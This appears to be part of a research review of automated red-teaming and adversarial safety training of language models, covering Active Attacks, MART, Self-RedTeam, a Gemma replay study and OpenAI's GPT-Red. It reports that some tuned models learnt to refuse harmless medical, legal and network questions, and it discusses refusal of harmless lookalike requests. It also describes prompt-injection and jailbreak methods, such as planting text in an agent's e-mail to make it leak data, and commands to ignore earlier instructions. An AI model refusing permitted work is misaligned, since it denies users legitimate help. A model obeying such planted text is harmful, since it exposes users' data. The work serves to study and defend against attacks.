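One round of search and training leaves weaknesses partly because the attacker concentrates on whatever earns the most reward. Consider again the toy attacks A and B, with harm scores of 0.9 and 0.6. An attacker trained with a light penalty for unnatural prompts (β = 0.1) writes A about 95% of the time, so the training data mostly teaches the target to refuse A. If fine-tuning lowers A's score to 0.05, the same attacker, trained again, will write B almost every time. A second round of fine-tuning can then lower B's score.

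Novelty rewards also push the attacker away from an attack A that it has already found, but they compare texts, so a reworded A may count as new. Fine-tuning lowers the harm score of every prompt that the tuned target refuses, however it is worded. This depends on how well the fine-tuning generalises, because if the target learns to refuse only the exact wording of A, the attacker can use a paraphrase. Later rounds may also undo earlier ones, since a target trained only on a newer attack B may start answering A again.

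### How Active Attacks works

Active Attacks, the method of Yun and colleagues, adds repetition to a GFlowNet search. The attacker trains for 5,000 steps in total, and the target changes every 1,000 steps:

1. The attacker writes prompts of 5 to 20 tokens, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. Successful prompts go into a store that lasts for the whole run.
2. After 1,000 steps, the researchers fine-tune the target to refuse the stored prompts.
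3. The researchers reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty the buffer of past prompts that it learns from.
4. The reset attacker searches against the tuned target.

The reset matters because an attacker that has specialised in A gives B a very low probability and would need many steps to switch to B. Its buffer is also out of date because the scores in it came from the target before fine-tuning.

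By default, the target goes through four of these intermediate fine-tunings. Yun and colleagues then train a final attacker to imitate the pooled prompts from every round, draw 1,024 prompts from it, and use those for the final safety fine-tuning. The final target therefore learns from all the rounds, which avoids favouring the most recent attacks. The intermediate fine-tunings added only 1 hour 18 minutes to a search of about 22.5 hours.

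The published examples suggest that the attacker switches to new kinds of attack when search and training are repeated. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B, the plain GFlowNet's examples are all about finding out where somebody lives, while those from Active Attacks cover six of Llama Guard's 11 risk categories.

But some of the new "attacks" are harmless questions about the standard treatment for tetanus, Spain's laws against attacking people, and how to keep other users off one's own network. Llama Guard flagged the exchanges as unqualified specialist advice, so the target may have learnt to refuse such questions. Repetition could make this problem worse, because harmless prompts that the judge wrongly flags can still earn rewards after the easy attacks stop doing so. The general benchmarks that Yun and colleagues ran afterwards would not show whether the model had become too cautious about medicine or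 law.

### What the average defence rates include

The defence rate, averaged over four targets and six attack methods, was 99.7% after training on prompts from Active Attacks and 91.0% after training on prompts from the plain GFlowNet. The table shows these results as attack success rates (ASRs), each averaged over the four targets.

| Test attacks | Untuned | Tuned on GFlowNet | Tuned on Active Attacks |
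|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Imitation | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| REINFORCE | 92% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Curiosity rewards | 82% | 16% | 0.7% |
| GFlowNet | 97% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Active Attacks | 89% | 28% | 0.4% |

Each average includes attacks from the method that supplied the training data, which favours both methods. Active Attacks still leads without those attacks (the last two rows), with a defence rate of 99.7% compared with 94.1% for the GFlowNet. The "examples" and imitation attacks hardly worked on the untuned targets, so only the REINFORCE and curiosity-reward attacks really test the defences against other methods. On those two, the defence rate is 99.6% for Active Attacks and 88.5% for the GFlowNet.

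The lead on those outside attacks comes from very few runs, though. Yun and colleagues ran each of the two outside attackers three times against each of four targets, for a total of 24 tests per type of tuned model. The published means and spreads imply that the GFlowNet-tuned copies blocked nearly everything in 21 tests and let most attacks through in the other three, while the copies tuned on Active Attacks had no such failures. Both outside attackers tend to repeat one idea, so each test is close to a single trial, and the difference between three failures and none could be due to chance.

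The earlier comparison, in which 31% of Active Attacks prompts got past a GFlowNet-tuned copy but only 0.07% succeeded in the reverse test, comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B alone. The averages across all four targets are 28% and about 0.24%, a factor of about 115. The abstract reports a gain of more than 400 times, but this is based on the 0.07% figure, which is only about two prompts from three sets of 1,024. The direction of the result is much better supported than its size, because more than 20% of Active Attacks prompts got past the GFlowNet-tuned copy of every target.

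The pooled prompts, found by attacking Qwen2.5-1.5B, were also useful for training other models. Yun and colleagues used them to fine-tune nine, including much larger ones. The tuned Llama-3.3-70B blocked an average of 99.3% of the test attacks, compared with 70.5% after training on GFlowNet prompts. These averages again include attacks from Active Attacks itself, and the attackers had been trained against Qwen2.5-1.5B, not the larger models.

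### Does levelling off mean the weaknesses are gone?

The variety of prompts from Active Attacks rose with each round and levelled off after about five. Yun and colleagues conclude that a few rounds are enough to cover the different kinds of attack. However, variety would also level off if the target had other weaknesses that the attacker was unable to find.

Suppose a target has 1,000 weaknesses and the attacker can only write prompts that exploit 300 of them. The variety of attacks will stop rising as the number of weaknesses found approaches 300, although another 700 remain. In Active Attacks, every reset returns the attacker to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which still can't write more than 20 tokens, so it can't produce a role-play scenario or a conversation over several messages, no matter how many rounds are run.

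One of Yun and colleagues' results suggests that the attacker was part of the limit. When they switched to a larger attacker with 3 billion parameters, 97% of its prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 87% or 77% for the smaller attacker, depending on which of two published figures applies. But the larger attacker's prompts were less varied by cosine distance, so it didn't clearly find more kinds of weakness.

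At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 attack the same coding agent in ten scenarios where the goal was to make it leak data. Both used the same tools and could carry lessons from one attempt to the next. They did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. If OpenAI had used only GPT-5.5, the agent would have seemed to have no further weaknesses.

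To tell whether a loop has run out of weaknesses to find, researchers would have to attack the final target with a different attacker, preferably a stronger one that uses a different format. Active Attacks tests its final models by replaying stored prompts, mostly from attackers of the same size and with the same length limit.

### Training the attacker and the target together

Active Attacks restarts the attacker in every round, while other methods keep training the same attacker so that it can build on what it has learnt.

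*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, using a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with little safety training. The team wrote about 2,400 attack prompts by hand and used some of them to start the attacker. In each round, the attacker writes variations on the prompts that worked in the previous round, and the successful variations become its new training data. The target trains on its own best answers, which must score well for both safety and helpfulness, so a bare refusal usually doesn't qualify.

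The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model classified as violations. The hand-written test prompts come from the same collection as the training seeds, while Anthropic's prompts come from outside the search and training loop.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's collection | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
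| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Between the first and second rounds, violations fell by about a third on both fixed sets, but the attacker's new prompts succeeded slightly more often. Researchers who looked only at the fixed sets would have overestimated the progress. The gains on Anthropic's prompts shrank from 11.7 points in the first round to 0.4 in the fourth.

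Ge and colleagues stopped the loop there because too few attacks succeeded to supply training data for another round. About a tenth of the new attacks still worked, so the model still had weaknesses. The researchers suggest that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, written by people or produced by other methods.

Human annotators also found a smaller improvement than the safety reward model, which was used both to choose the training data and to grade the results. On the hand-written prompts, the reward model measured a fall of 85%, while the annotators measured a fall of 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. On Anthropic's prompts, the annotators measured a fall from 12.1% to 4.9%. Training repeatedly on the same reward model's scores gives the language model several chances to learn the reward model's errors.

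Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, go further and update the attacker and defender continuously. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and as the defender, it responds to the rewritten version. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything loses half the time.

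They also give a theoretical argument for training both sides. Suppose the defender's gain is always the attacker's loss, a safe answer scores at least zero, a harmful answer scores below zero, and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium. So the defender must give a safe answer to every prompt at equilibrium.

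The argument uses the reward model's definition of safe and assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt. Real attackers can't, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach. The theorem describes an ideal end point, so it can't be used to predict how safe a model will be after a given amount of training.

Their tests do include live attacks from outside the loop: PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several messages. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after Self-RedTeam for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Neither judge was used in training.

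| Attack | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

X-Teaming belongs in the bottom right cell of the grid of held-out tests because it uses a format outside the search space and adapts to the tuned target. Self-RedTeam lowered X-Teaming's success rate on all three models, but the attack still worked at least 62% of the time. The gains against PAIR, which uses single messages like those in training, were proportionally much larger.

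To test whether the moving attacker helps, Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on a fixed set of prompts. The table compares the two approaches on Qwen2.5-14B. In the versions "with ordinary answers", the model also trained on the original model's answers to ordinary requests.

| Training | ASR: WildJailbreak | ASR: DAN | Harmless lookalikes refused | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
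| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 0.8% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, with ordinary answers | 50.5% | 10.4% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary answers | 37.2% | 10.6% | 3.1% | 38.1% |

Self-play alone gave the best protection, but the quality of ordinary answers dropped sharply. Adding ordinary answers to the training data restored the quality but reduced the protection. With them added, self-play no longer had an advantage over fixed attacks on DAN, but it kept one on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting requests. Self-play without the ordinary answers used about 50% more training examples than the fixed approach, so some of its larger lead may come from extra training.

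Encouragingly, the self-play models in the table refused less than 5% of harmless lookalikes, whereas Jiang and colleagues' model in *WildTeaming at Scale* refused 54.8% after training on jailbreaks alone. Much of this difference is probably because half of the starting requests were harmless. Reasoning before answering also helped, at least for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 93.6% of the lookalikes with reasoning and 52.8% without it. For comparison, Liu and colleagues applied a version of latent adversarial training to the same model. It blocked nearly every harmful answer, but the model then answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 92.4%.

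There is also evidence that attacks stay more varied when the defender is trained alongside the attacker, as in self-play. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic from WildTeaming's list of 35. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

*MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models for the attacker and the defender, so that one set of weights isn't trained toward opposite aims. *CHASE* (2026) alternates between the attacker and the defender. In each round, it collects the attacks that succeed and then trains the defender on selected refusals.

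### Replaying attacks across Gemma generations

Developers regularly update their models, so researchers can study repeated rounds without doing the training themselves, by attacking successive releases. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran a MAP-Elites search three times against each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The grid resembled the one in Mitra's earlier search, but with HarmBench's risk categories in place of prompt length. Mitra then replayed the prompts in each archive on the other three generations.

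New searches had an ASR of 21.3% on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. The rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 probably isn't an artifact of the search, because plain HarmBench requests also succeeded more often on Gemma 3 (11.3%, compared with 5.2% on Gemma 2). All three runs on Gemma 3 had higher ASRs than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with only three runs per model, no difference between two models could be statistically significant by the usual standard.

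Replayed archives did much worse than new searches, with ASRs between 1.4% and 7.9%. Attacks found against Gemma 3 succeeded only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, about a fifth of the rate for a new search. Attacks tailored to one model seem to be much less effective on any other, even an older one. Archives from later generations succeeded only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, which was trained before those generations existed and so can't have been trained on the attacks. The low rate on Gemma 4 therefore may not mean that Google fixed the old weaknesses.

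Google isn't known to have trained any Gemma model on these archives, so the study can't show what repeated archive training does. But its results show that old attacks can stop working without any training against them, which helps in interpreting replayed tests. This effect may be smaller after fine-tuning on a small archive, which changes a model far less than building a new generation does. Researchers could measure it by replaying the attacks on a copy of the model fine-tuned on unrelated data.

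The attack success rate for cybercrime fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4, but the rate for misinformation was still 53% on Gemma 4. A falling average can therefore hide a category in which attacks still often succeed.

These figures depend heavily on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 70-billion-parameter judge agreed with 34 of the 46 verdicts of "harmful" that Mitra checked. An earlier version of the study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which made the replayed ASRs 6 to 16 times higher.

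### Developers' own loops

In 2025, Google described adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini against prompt injection, and that December OpenAI described a trained attacker for its browser agent. OpenAI's GPT-Red extends the approach to training on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2.

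GPT-Red learns by playing against a group of defender models that train at the same time:

1. The system draws a task for an agent, one of the defenders, and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as the body of an e-mail.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the agent to send out private data. It tries drafts on the defender, reads the reactions, and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't control.
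4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. It earns rewards for resisting and for finishing the user's task, and GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal.
5. Both models train on the results.

In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learnt to resist one strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Early attacks included simple commands to ignore earlier instructions, and later ones included text that imitated the target's own reasoning. Defenders trained against this changing attacker improved faster and were more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against fixed attackers, even when a fixed attacker could test its drafts on the defender.

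In early runs with a single defender, however, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies even though the defender kept learning. Using several defenders, each robust to different attacks, pushed the attacker to search for each one's particular weaknesses. Yun and colleagues address the same risk of collapse by resetting the attacker.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red generated, along with its many other training tasks. The results on held-out tests varied widely:

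| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and datasets and a domain kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge | ASR below 4% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the same challenge, replayed | Resisted 100% |

Resistance in the top row is low partly because OpenAI reserved the strongest attacks for testing. Grading errors also prevent any model from reaching a perfect score on some of these tests.

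The new GPT-Red attacks are the most demanding test in one respect, because the attacker could query the finished model. ASR fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, though the releases differed in many other ways. ASR is an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker could still succeed when it is low. At 3% per attempt, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds. However, OpenAI ran the test without the additional protections on its deployed models, so real attacks should succeed less often.

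GPT-Red also generated the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, though not in these scenarios. The human attacks come from an independent source, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed, and the Gemma results show that replaying old attacks may give only weak evidence of robustness. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in more of the challenge's scenarios than people had, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red hasn't tried.

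Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that attackers who adapt to a published defence usually beat it. In an equivalent test of GPT-5.6, skilled people would write new attacks against the finished model and revise them each time they failed.
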